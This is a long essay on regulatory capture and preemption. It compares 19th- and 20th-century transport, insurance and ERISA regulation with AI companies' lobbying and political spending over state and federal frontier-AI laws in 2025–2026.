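Transport regulation sheltered existing firms mainly by requiring newcomers to win certificates, setting minimum prices, and approving price agreements. Regulators could also approve mergers and exempt them from antitrust law, which helped AT&T and later the railroads. Maximum rates and the ban on charging more for shorter trips mainly helped customers, although the maximum rates also hurt a challenger like the Erie. The ban on rebates is harder to classify because it protected small shippers but also discouraged price cuts.

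| Feature of transport regulation | Counterpart in AI proposals |
|---|---|
| Certificates for new carriers | Licences for frontier models, which officials considered after Mythos but the Great American AI Act omits |
| Minimum or maximum prices | None |
| Approved price agreements | None |
| Mergers outside antitrust law | None |
| Published rates | None for prices, although published safety frameworks also let rivals see one another's practices |
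| Federal orders against state rates that favoured local merchants | None, as the proposed preemption does not depend on showing such favouritism |
| The 1994 ban on state trucking rates | The 2025 moratorium, which was far broader and would have covered safety laws too |

AI policy has no counterpart to the pricing rules, which were the Commission's most direct way of protecting companies from competition. Licensing is the one strong feature that AI policy could still copy. A trucking applicant had to show that the market needed another carrier, whereas a challenger to the leading AI developers would get a safety licence if its model was safe enough to release. The licence would be closer to the 1935 system if it exempted models already on sale or let the leading developers object to a rival's application.

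The independent verification organizations in the Obernolte and Trahan draft are a milder case. The government would license the assessors, but a developer would not need a certificate before releasing a model. The assessors could still become a bottleneck if few of them qualified and the leading developers had already booked their time.

The 1994 trucking law is the best precedent for the view that preemption would help challengers, but it displaced state laws that had kept companies out or held prices up. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do neither, so removing them would open much less of the market. Frontier AI also looks more like the part of trucking that needed a network of depots than the part where anyone with a truck could start, and the number of firms in the depot-based part fell after the barriers were removed.

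Trucking licences lasted from 1935 to 1980, long after trucks had stopped being a new threat to the railroads, because the truckers and their union had become powerful enough to defend the licences. The draft's federal duties would expire after three years, so any firms they protected would have to persuade Congress to renew them by about 2029.

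## Why did insurers ask for federal regulation and then defend the states?

Congress gave railroads and truckers a federal regulator but never gave insurers one, though they began asking in 1865, more than twenty years before it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. By the 1930s the industry was fighting the federal supervision it had once campaigned for. States still license insurers and oversee their finances, their policies and many of their prices. The main exception is employer health plans, many of which Congress exempted from state regulation in 1974 while setting few federal rules in its place.

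### The campaign that began in 1865

Many state insurance laws of the 1860s protected local companies. Virginia required out-of-state insurers to deposit $30,000 to $50,000 in bonds but required none from its own, according to Robbins's *Federal vs. State Supervision of Insurance*, a paper from the late 1930s. *Going National* (Merkel, 1991), a history of the life insurers' campaign, describes California's law as the most onerous, with a requirement of $75,000.

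Established companies in New York had already used state law in the same way to entrench themselves. The historian Sharon Ann Murphy describes how life insurers owned by shareholders lobbied in 1849 against mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders and could start with very little capital. The state began requiring new companies to have $100,000 of capital, and two years later it made every life insurer deposit $100,000. Twelve out-of-state companies left New York, so only two remained to compete with the local ones, and few new mutuals formed until the 1890s.

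In November 1865 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire insurers' new trade body, resolved to ask Congress to "essentially nationalize the business of Insurance" by putting it under federal law. Members of Congress introduced several such bills over the next three years. The life insurers formed their own association in 1866 and gave each company one vote, plus another for every million dollars of reserves beyond the first, so a company with $20 million in reserve had 20 votes and one with $1 million had one.

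Insurers had mixed motives. Dealing with many states was a real nuisance, and the insurance commissioners of Massachusetts and Connecticut also favoured federal supervision in 1865. But Randall (1999), in the law review article *Insurance Regulation in the United States*, adds that insurers presumed federal regulation would be weak, while some states were aggressive. Hennosy, in *Collateral damage*, a trade-magazine column hostile to the big insurers, thinks they wanted what the National Bank Act had given the large banks, a submissive federal supervisor that would keep state officials away.

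### Paul v. Virginia

When the bills stalled, the fire insurers turned to the courts. In 1866 several New York companies appointed Samuel Paul as their agent in Virginia and refused to make the deposit. Virginia denied him a licence, he sold a fire policy anyway, and a court fined him $50. The insurers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. They argued that Virginia was denying them privileges that the Constitution guarantees to citizens of other states. They also argued that selling insurance across state lines was interstate commerce, so the power to regulate it belonged to Congress.

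The Court rejected both arguments in 1869. It held that a corporation was not a citizen in the relevant sense and that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce at all. The policy took effect only when the agent delivered it in Virginia, which made it a local contract under local law. The insurers had sued to escape state regulation, but the ruling seemed to bar Congress from ever replacing it with federal regulation.

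State officials then tried to make their rules uniform themselves. Delegates from 19 states met in 1871, and their association, now called the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still drafts model laws for states to adopt.

### Senator Dryden's bill

The life insurers went back to Congress in the 1900s. Their best-placed advocate was John Dryden, the founder of the Prudential Insurance Company and a senator from New Jersey. In 1905 he sent a questionnaire to about 8,000 associations and individuals, and more than 88% of the 7,454 who answered his main question favoured federal regulation. The poll is poor evidence of public opinion, because he chose whom to ask and the question described the idea as President Roosevelt's. In January 1906 he introduced a bill for federal regulation in the Senate.

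Charlton Lewis, who represented the life insurers in an earlier attempt in 1903, had said openly that they wanted to be rid of the burden of "multiplied, unenlightened, and oppressive supervision" by the states. Robbins likewise concludes that the executives' real objective was to escape state supervision as it then existed. Roosevelt, by contrast, wanted federal regulation because he thought national companies needed a government large enough to control them. In a November 1905 letter to the governor of Minnesota, he agreed that the states should act together if Congress would not.

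Congress passed none of the more than twenty insurance bills that Merkel counts between December 1904 and May 1906. The campaign ended in 1913, when New York Life challenged a Montana tax and the Supreme Court again held that insurance was not commerce.

### New York's Armstrong laws

The states did act, New York most forcefully. In 1905 newspapers reported that executives of the Equitable Life Assurance Society were spending policyholders' money on extravagances and payoffs to politicians. The legislature set up the Armstrong Committee to investigate every life insurer operating in the state. The committee found that insurers spent heavily on lobbying and created subsidiaries to get around investment limits, and that agents tricked customers into dropping rivals' policies. It also criticised the state's insurance department for allowing these practices.

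New York's 1906 laws restricted investments, lobbying and political contributions. They also banned deferred-dividend policies, under which a company held back dividends for ten to twenty years and then shared them among the customers who were still alive and still paying. By Murphy's account, such policies made up about two-thirds of all life policies in 1905. Nineteen other states passed similar legislation. New York already required any life insurer doing business there to follow New York law everywhere else too. The Massachusetts commissioner said that New York's supervision would in a sense be "a national supervision".

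The legislature also capped how much new insurance a large New York company could sell in a year. *Life Insurance Activity*, a newspaper item from the time, gives the limit as $150 million. New York Life had sold more than $70 million in half a year, and according to the item, no other company was selling nearly as much as the law allowed. When New York Life turned away a policy that one of its agents had sold, the agent sued. The company told the court that it also considered the cap unconstitutional, but the New York Appellate Division (1909) upheld the law.

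Over the next decades, the three companies that had dominated the industry lost their lead. The table shows each company's share of all life insurers' assets, using figures from Conklin, in *Institutional Size*.

| Company | 1900 | 1950 | Position under New York's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable | 17.5% | 8.9% | capped |
| New York Life | 15.0% | 8.3% | capped |
| Metropolitan | 3.6% | 16.2% | exempt |
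| Prudential | 2.4% | 13.9% | not a New York company |

Mutual Life of New York, the largest insurer in 1900, had fallen out of the top five by 1950. The three largest companies held 51.2% of the industry's assets in 1900 and 39% in 1950. These figures come from Conklin, who worked for a life insurer and was arguing that the industry was competitive, but anyone could check them.

The cap probably explains only a little of this, since it seems to have constrained just one of the three old leaders and the other two fell as well. The scandal had hurt the old leaders, and the ban on deferred dividends removed the product that most of the industry depended on. Metropolitan and Prudential also had their own business in small policies, whose premiums agents collected weekly from working-class families. That appears to be why Metropolitan escaped the cap, which exempted companies that did more than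 half their business in a certain kind of insurance.

Strict state regulation did not keep newcomers out. The industry had 106 companies in 1904, and 288 more started in the ten years from 1905. Murphy credits the reforms with restoring public confidence in life insurance, which helped new companies most because they had no reputation of their own. But the exemption in the cap left one company that was already large free to grow. By 1938 Metropolitan and Prudential had nearly 44% of the dollar value of insurance held by the 26 largest life insurers, according to Time's *Insurance Big 26*. An AI law that put duties only on certain types of developer could likewise help a large company that fell outside the definition.

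### The industry changes sides

New York's insurance superintendent reported in 1936 that the industry as a whole was "bitterly opposed to Federal supervision". Robbins gives several reasons. The courts had made a federal takeover look hopeless, insurance had prospered under the states, and companies feared that a federal regulator would add a fiftieth set of rules on top of the existing 49. They had also begun to wonder whether federal rules might be worse, since a bad decision in Washington would apply everywhere instead of in one state or district.

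State supervision had become comfortable for insurers partly because it did little to control their prices. Most states had some law on insurance prices, but a later study quoted by Randall described rate-making in the early 1940s as still "largely uncontrolled." Fire insurers set their rates jointly, through bureaus that covered several states.

Missouri was stricter, and 139 insurance companies sued when its superintendent resisted their rate increases. A court let them charge the higher rates but held the extra money until the case ended. In the late 1930s a new superintendent, Emmett O'Malley, agreed to a settlement that gave the insurers higher future rates and 80% of the held money. In return, 134 fire insurers made substantial payoffs. This was a crude case of regulatory capture at the state level.

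Missouri's attorney general sued the companies and, because they had fixed prices across state lines, also took the matter to the U.S. Justice Department. In 1942 a federal grand jury indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association and its 198 member companies for conspiring to fix fire insurance rates. The trial court dismissed the case, ruling that insurance was not commerce, so the precedent that insurers had spent decades trying to overturn now protected them.

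The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1944, by four votes to three. It held that insurance was interstate commerce and that the antitrust laws applied. The earlier cases had all concerned state laws, and the Court noted that it was deciding for the first time whether an Act of Congress could reach insurance sold across state lines. The industry had argued for Samuel Paul that insurance was interstate commerce, but by 1944 it wanted the Court to reject that argument.

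### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

Insurers had prepared for defeat by backing a 1943 bill to exempt themselves from antitrust law, but it failed in the Senate. The NAIC then drafted its own bill, because the ruling also threatened the states' power to regulate and tax insurers. Congress passed that bill in 1945, with some changes, as the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

The Act does nearly the opposite of preemption, because a general federal law gives way to a conflicting state insurance law unless Congress wrote the federal law specifically about insurance. The antitrust laws apply to insurance only to the extent that the states do not regulate it, although boycotts and coercion remain illegal everywhere. Competing insurers may therefore pool data on past losses to help them set prices, as long as a state actively regulates the organisation that pools the data. NAIC (2023) points out that authority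 would pass to the Federal Trade Commission if the states stopped regulating.

The exemption gave insurers a reason to want state regulation, since without state regulation they would face federal prosecutors. They sat on a committee that helped the commissioners draft model state laws, and most states had adopted those laws by the early 1950s. Congress left the exemption alone for more than seventy years before withdrawing it from health and dental insurers in January 2021.

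Insurers mostly preferred whichever regulator demanded less of them. In the 1860s they asked for federal regulation because they faced strict states and expected a federal bureau to be weak. By 1944 they were defending state regulation because the states let them agree on prices, while federal prosecutors had indicted them. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a law-firm blog, uses 1943 testimony by Francis Biddle, the attorney general prosecuting them, to describe an industry that coordinated closely while resisting meaningful oversight. When the insurance commissioners' association pushed for stricter controls in the 1990s, insurers beat back the effort, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Randall cites.

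The pattern has exceptions. Influential companies opposed a New York insurance department in 1856, then asked for one in 1859 after the state auditor found six fire insurers insolvent. They wanted more regulation because failures at other companies were frightening their own customers. Leading AI developers could support a safety regulator for the same reason, since an accident caused by a careless rival would hurt them too.

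### The optional federal charter

The industry split after 1999, when Congress let banks, brokerages and insurers share an owner. Banks could choose a state or federal regulator, and large life insurers wanted the same choice. An optional federal charter would have let an insurer choose federal regulation and avoid most state rules. In Senate Banking Committee (2006) testimony, the life insurers complained of a "patchwork system of state laws and regulations", as opponents of state AI laws do now.

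Each state had to approve a new policy before a company could sell it there, and one insurance executive told Insurance Journal (2005) that this could take two years. Life insurers were competing with banks and brokerages that could bring out savings products faster. They also argued for lighter regulation in general. Grace and Klein (2009) explain in *The Future of Insurance Regulation* that car and home insurers had another motive. Many states restricted their prices, and the federal charter bills would have ruled out price regulation. These companies cared more about the content of the federal rules than about having a single set of rules.

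State regulators opposed the charter, along with state and regional insurers and many agents. An insurer that sells in one state already has one regulator, so the charter would save it nothing and would expose it to national rivals with lower costs. The patchwork of state rules protected small insurers because it burdened only companies that operated in many states, which were the large ones. In the fixed-cost argument, by contrast, small firms suffer most from a patchwork. The small insurers seem to have feared more competition, so opposition from small firms is poor evidence that a federal rule would entrench the leaders.

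Critics also doubted that insurers would keep a choice between state and federal regulation. PropertyCasualty360's *Paper Finds OFC Option Could Pose a Problem* (2009) reports the insurance economist Martin Grace's warning that a company might find it too expensive to return to state regulation. States and the federal government would then have little reason to compete for companies by regulating well. Grace still called himself "uncomfortable but dimly in favor" of a national regulator. Robert Detlefsen, whose chapter Grace and Klein summarise, worried that Congress might forbid insurers to set prices by risk, leaving no state with different rules for comparison.

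### What did fifty regulators cost?

Grace and Klein report that the average life insurer held licences in 25 states and the average property and liability insurer in 16. Researchers tried to estimate the cost of being licensed in many states in several studies, most of them for the American Council of Life Insurers, which was lobbying for the charter.

| Study | What it estimated for a year | Amount |
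|---|---|---|
| Industry survey, 2005 | life insurers' cost of complying with state regulation | $1.1 billion |
| The same survey | the part caused by differences between states | $600 million |
| Steven Pottier, 2007 | savings from an optional federal charter | $5.7 billion |
| Laureen Regan | savings on agents' licences | $268–377 million |

ThinkAdvisor (2005) reports that the survey covered more than 100 life insurers with about 41% of the country's premiums. In ThinkAdvisor's 2007 report, Pottier, an economist at the University of Georgia, called his estimate conservative. It covered duplicated compliance costs, including licence fees and state examination costs, but left out state premium taxes. An agents' association that opposed the charter called the tenfold jump from $600 million "fuzzy math" in PropertyCasualty360's *ACLI Touts OFC Study But IIABA Has Doubts* (2007). The objection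 is a good one, because Pottier's saving is five times what the survey said life insurers spent on state compliance in total. The two studies can both be right only if they counted very different things.

The survey's figures allow a rough check on the patchwork argument. They imply that compliance would still cost $500 million if every state had the same rules and a company had to comply only once, and that differences between states added 1.2 times that amount. For a company with 25 licences, each state after the first therefore added about 5% of the first state's cost (1.2 ÷ 24). That is consistent with state laws being about 95% the same, but together these small differences more than doubled the total cost.

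Grace and Klein also concluded, in *The Effects of an Optional Federal Charter on Competition*, that life insurance was already competitive in structure but that state regulation kept many insurers from being fully efficient. They thought a well-designed federal charter would probably increase competition, but the prediction was never tested. Car insurance offers some indirect evidence. In the same 2009 volume, Robert Litan and Phil O'Connor found that the average driver paid no more after New Jersey and South Carolina loosened their price rules. The gain came from removing a particular kind of rule, which both states did without any federal law.

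### AIG and the end of the charter

In September 2008 the federal government rescued American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers. Its losses came mainly from a subsidiary that was not an insurance company and had sold guarantees on mortgage investments. Grace and Klein expected the rescue to increase pressure for a federal regulator. A federal charter bill appeared in April 2009, and PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that two major insurers supported it while state regulators and agents opposed it.

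The crisis also weakened the case for the charter. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had supervised AIG's failed subsidiary, while the states had supervised AIG's insurance companies, which kept paying claims. Defenders of state regulation emphasized this, though the life insurance companies had also lost billions of dollars by lending out their securities and investing the proceeds badly.

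Federal supervision would now mean stricter rules for insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) described a Senate bill that would let federal banking regulators oversee insurers that threatened the financial system. Insurers were unhappy that it would also make those with more than $50 billion in assets pay into a fund for winding up failed companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that year, created a Federal Insurance Office to monitor the industry but left regulation with the states. In 2014, federal officials singled out MetLife, as Metropolitan is now called, for extra supervision, and the company sued and won.

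### ERISA and the gap it left

Congress preempted state insurance rules on a large scale only for employee benefits. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) responded mainly to failures of company pension plans, but it also covers employer-provided health insurance. It displaces state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". Earlier versions of the bill would have preempted only state laws on subjects the Act covered, which is close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock describes for AI. Shortly before the final vote, a committee reconciling the House and Senate bills replaced this narrower wording with the broader phrase.

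The Act lets states regulate insurance but forbids them to treat an employer's plan as an insurance company. Suppose two employers offer identical health benefits. One buys a policy from an insurer. The other pays its workers' medical bills from its own funds, an arrangement called self-funding, and hires the same insurer to process the claims. A state law requiring health insurance to cover mental health care binds the first plan but not the second. The Supreme Court accepted this distinction in a 1985 case about such a law in Massachusetts and applied it to protect a self-funded plan in 1990.

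For pensions, Congress replaced state law with detailed federal rules on funding and on when workers earn a right to their benefits. For health plans, it required little more than disclosure, a claims procedure, and a duty on those running the plan to act in members' interests. It set almost no rules on what a plan had to cover.

Every employer could use the gap, but large employers used it most. In the annual employer survey by KFF, a health research group, 44% of workers with employer coverage were in self-funded plans in 1999, and about two-thirds are today. The share is around four in five at firms with 200 or more workers and far lower at smaller ones, because a small employer cannot safely bear the risk. If one worker in a thousand has a $1 million medical bill in a given year, an employer with 20,000 workers can expect about 20 such bills (usually between 11 and 29), or about $1,000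 per worker. An employer with 20 workers has a 2% chance of a bill that comes to $50,000 per worker. Small employers can buy insurance against very large claims, but many find it simpler to buy an ordinary policy and accept the state's rules.

Some employers used their freedom to cut benefits. After a worker at H & H Music, a Texas company, told his employer that he had AIDS, the company switched to a self-funded plan and reduced its lifetime limit for AIDS-related claims from $1 million to $5,000. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that ERISA allowed this.

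Insurers gained as well, even when they sold ordinary policies to employers. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that ERISA blocked a Mississippi worker's state-law suit against an insurer that had repeatedly cut off his disability payments. Such a worker can sue under ERISA for the benefit but generally not for the harm caused by losing it. In 2004 the Court applied the same reasoning to two Texans who said they were injured because their health plans refused to pay for treatment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that the law required this, but described the result as a "regulatory vacuum" and urged Congress to fix it.

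Fraudsters also exploited the gap, selling cheap health cover to groups of small businesses and telling state regulators that ERISA barred states from regulating them. Congress restored the states' authority over these schemes in 1983, but confusion over who was responsible continued. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that such schemes left about 400,000 people with at least $123 million in unpaid medical bills between 1988 and mid-1991.

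Supporters of the preemption have a reasonable case. It lets a company with workers in forty states offer them all the same plan, and state requirements to cover particular treatments raise the cost of insurance, which might lead some employers to stop offering it. But Congress could have made the rules uniform by writing federal standards. It was slow to do so, and did not ban lifetime limits like the one H & H Music imposed until 2010, 36 years after ERISA. Meanwhile, the states could not fill the gap. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that Vermont could not even require self-funded plans to report their claims to a state health database, although no federal rule required the same report.

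The Great American AI Act would leave a similar gap for developers below its federal thresholds, but only for three years. ERISA set no end date, and large employers, who gained most from its preemption, still lobby to keep it.

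## What have the AI companies asked for?

Unlike large employers, which already have federal preemption under ERISA, AI companies have none to defend yet. Their requests show which law they hope to get, and several of those requests changed once states began passing laws on frontier AI.

### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws, arguing that they risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government reported. On 11 August 2025, while California's SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. According to PYMNTS, he asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay attacking the letter, calls the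 request regulatory arbitrage. OpenAI had already met the conditions for this safe harbour, so it would have had to do almost nothing more to comply, while a competitor that had signed neither agreement would have had to sign one first.

Six months later, with SB 53 in force, Lehane's *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) described the California and New York laws as landmark legislation. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI ultimately endorsed the California law.

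In May 2026 Lehane was calling OpenAI's new approach "reverse federalism". Normally Congress sets a national rule and the states work within it. Under Lehane's plan, large states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) presents this as a backup plan after OpenAI's push for a federal law stalled. Lehane was looking for a "critical mass" of states, and Illinois was next. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees objected, and that OpenAI then dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315, the law that requires annual audits.

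OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to build on the three state laws by requiring published safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits, and then to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep authority over other subjects, such as protecting children. This is one-to-one preemption with a ceiling, much narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

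OpenAI's plan would also require the most capable models to go through a government evaluation before release. This would be less strict than a licence, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a challenger would lose little time. Two smaller requests could matter more for competition. One would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, so a newcomer would need an evaluation before selling to the government. The other would have Congress give developers legal certainty to share threat intelligence and evaluation methods. This loosely resembles the antitrust exemptions that railroads and insurers won, but it would cover safety work, not prices.

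In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the Obernolte and Trahan draft a productive step forward. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources, "especially at start-ups and small companies". By September, OpenAI was backing more California bills and, according to Curi (2026) in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, enlarging its policy team. One of the bills, AB 1864, deals with AI-driven biological threats, Forkast reports. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had asked the federal government to remove state laws. It was now asking California for more of them, though it still wanted a federal ceiling.

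### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 and planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Three of those four states now have frontier laws. The network supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

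In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show $80.8 million. Part of the difference may be money held by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Another part may be unpaid pledges. The Brockmans were supposed to give a second $25 million, but Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

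OpenAI has distanced itself from the network, saying in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it has given to no super PAC and that no outside group speaks for it. But a month earlier, the head of Build American AI had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this, and Lehane says he only gave advice when the network was starting. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI contributed because the nonprofit's donors are secret.

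The network's main opponent is Public First, an Anthropic-backed group of super PACs that wants stronger safeguards. The table shows how some of their larger or closer contests ended, using figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
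| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | none listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R) | none listed | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | none listed | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, so his defeat was Leading the Future's clearest success. The success was limited because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had by then endorsed the RAISE Act, though it was still spending millions against Bores.

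After the primaries, the AI networks moved their spending to safer races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

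The money may have bought more than these losses suggest. Leading the Future copied its structure from the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that those super PACs reward loyalty by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. A member of Congress in a safe seat will still be in office when a preemption bill comes up for a vote.

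### Anthropic's position

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, the only major developer to do so that year according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. Anthropic then supported progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts bill would make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wants the states to converge on the same law, whereas Anthropic's approach depends on each state going further than the last.

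On 10 June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The company wanted mandatory independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Its accompanying framework would ultimately let the government block dangerous deployments, a power OpenAI's plan leaves out. Anthropic therefore accepts preemption in principle but asks for stricter federal rules in return than OpenAI does.

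The company also spends on politics. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $20 million from Anthropic to Public First's nonprofit arm. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The restriction probably makes less difference than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for elections.

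### Is Anthropic pursuing regulatory capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

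Amodei was right about SB 53, because a law that puts its heaviest duties on a handful of large companies, including Anthropic, is a poor way to keep small ones out. Sacks's charge fits the June 2026 framework better. Its compute threshold is lower than the states' and could cover much smaller companies unless lawmakers added a revenue test. A power to block releases could also delay challengers much as a licence would. The threshold would cover many of Anthropic's own models too, but the company could still gain if its rivals' costs rose more.

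However, Anthropic was on poor terms with the regulator it would supposedly capture. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Relations were improving by June, but the Defense Secretary had turned down its request to reconsider. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes critics who think Anthropic's preferred policies would benefit its business. They might, and Anthropic might also believe in them. It would then be both a "bootlegger", who profits from a regulation, and a "Baptist", who supports it on principle, though in Yandle's account these are usually different people.

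### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The other large companies have mostly asked for less state regulation. Google's submission to the White House in March 2025, like OpenAI's, supported preempting state laws on frontier models. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised it.

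Meta has set aside money for state politics. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists committees with $45 million and $20 million that had not yet spent the money, as well as $1.9 million of spending that includes state races in Texas and Illinois. The $20 million is for California, and Meta would have little reason to set it aside if it were sure that Congress would soon take over AI regulation.

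### The investors' case for small companies

Andreessen Horowitz's legal argument appears in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which proposes that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits state burdens on interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning to rule against Illinois in the Wabash case. The paper argues that many state bills require complex and expensive procedures and impose costs outside the state that far exceed the benefits inside it.

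The argument that preemption would help start-ups is that those procedures are a fixed compliance cost, which is a heavier burden for small companies. That argument is fair where a law has no size threshold, as with California's AB 2013 on training data.

The argument that state AI laws hurt small companies applies poorly to the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, but it also invests in OpenAI, so when a group it backs opposes a law in the name of small companies, that isn't independent evidence that they would suffer. A survey of founders with no stake in a leading developer would be better evidence.

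### Does the industry want one regulator or none?

*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, an opinion essay, argues that the industry would rather have no new rules at all and finds the patchwork of state laws a tolerable second best. Critics of preemption usually assume instead that leading companies want a single friendly regulator. According to the essay, companies would accept serious federal rules in exchange for preemption if state laws were as damaging as they claim. In 2025 their allies instead sought a ten-year ban on state AI laws and offered nothing in return.

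The essay uses the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 as its precedent. The bill would have preempted state privacy laws and limited the personal data that companies could collect, and a House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. Advertisers had asked for a federal privacy law for years but opposed the limits because these would have hurt targeted advertising. Technology companies objected to letting individuals sue, and to exemptions that left some older state laws in force. The bill never reached a vote in the full House, and state privacy laws have multiplied since. The industry helped write some of them, and the essay cites an investigation by The Markup that linked technology lobbyists to privacy bills in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Washington.

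Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and other Californians also opposed the bill, objecting that it would weaken their state's privacy law. The Speaker largely decides which bills get a vote. So companies turned down a trade they said they wanted, but it might not have passed even if they had accepted it.

The essay also cites the $211 billion that investors put into American AI start-ups in 2025, 85% more than the year before. This is good evidence that state laws are not severely holding back the industry as a whole. But total investment is a poor guide to how the laws affect a ten-person company selling hiring software, and most state AI laws had barely taken effect at the time.

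Several predictions from the capture theories help to distinguish the two readings. If companies want whichever regulator is friendlier, they should switch sides when the other regulator becomes friendlier. This fits OpenAI, which turned to the states when Congress stalled, and Anthropic, which defended state laws while its relations with the administration were bad. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concludes that OpenAI has consistently aimed to control how the rules are written. The prediction about standards also fits, since OpenAI wants Congress to start from state laws that the company already has to follow. The prediction about entry does not fit, because OpenAI's plan has no licence and lets a late evaluation lapse.

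The political spending is too large to be explained by savings on compliance. In the fixed-cost model, replacing three similar state laws with one national law saves a company about $400,000 a year. At that rate, one company would need 94 years to recover the $37.6 million that Leading the Future spent directly on candidates, and five companies would need almost 19. Its donors were presumably more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. This fits both readings, since a federal ceiling and a moratorium would each stop those laws.

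The "no new rule" reading fits the 2025 campaigns and Andreessen Horowitz's position since then. It fits OpenAI less well after June 2026, when the company named the kind of federal duties that the essay, apparently published earlier, complains nobody would offer. OpenAI's change resembles that of many railroads in the 1880s, which backed the mildest bill likely to pass. Three states had enacted frontier laws or were about to, and Mythos had made federal action more likely, so asking for no rules had become unrealistic. Neither reading fits Anthropic neatly, because it supported binding state laws before any federal offer existed.

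The companies' requests are evidence of what they expect from a law, but those expectations can be wrong. Railroad leaders who asked for a federal commission in the 1880s did not foresee that it would refuse the rate increase railroads requested in 1910. Anthropic has proposed a government power to block dangerous models, and the government may not use it as the company expects. Two days after the company's June statement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

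## Whom would the 2026 bills in Congress favour?

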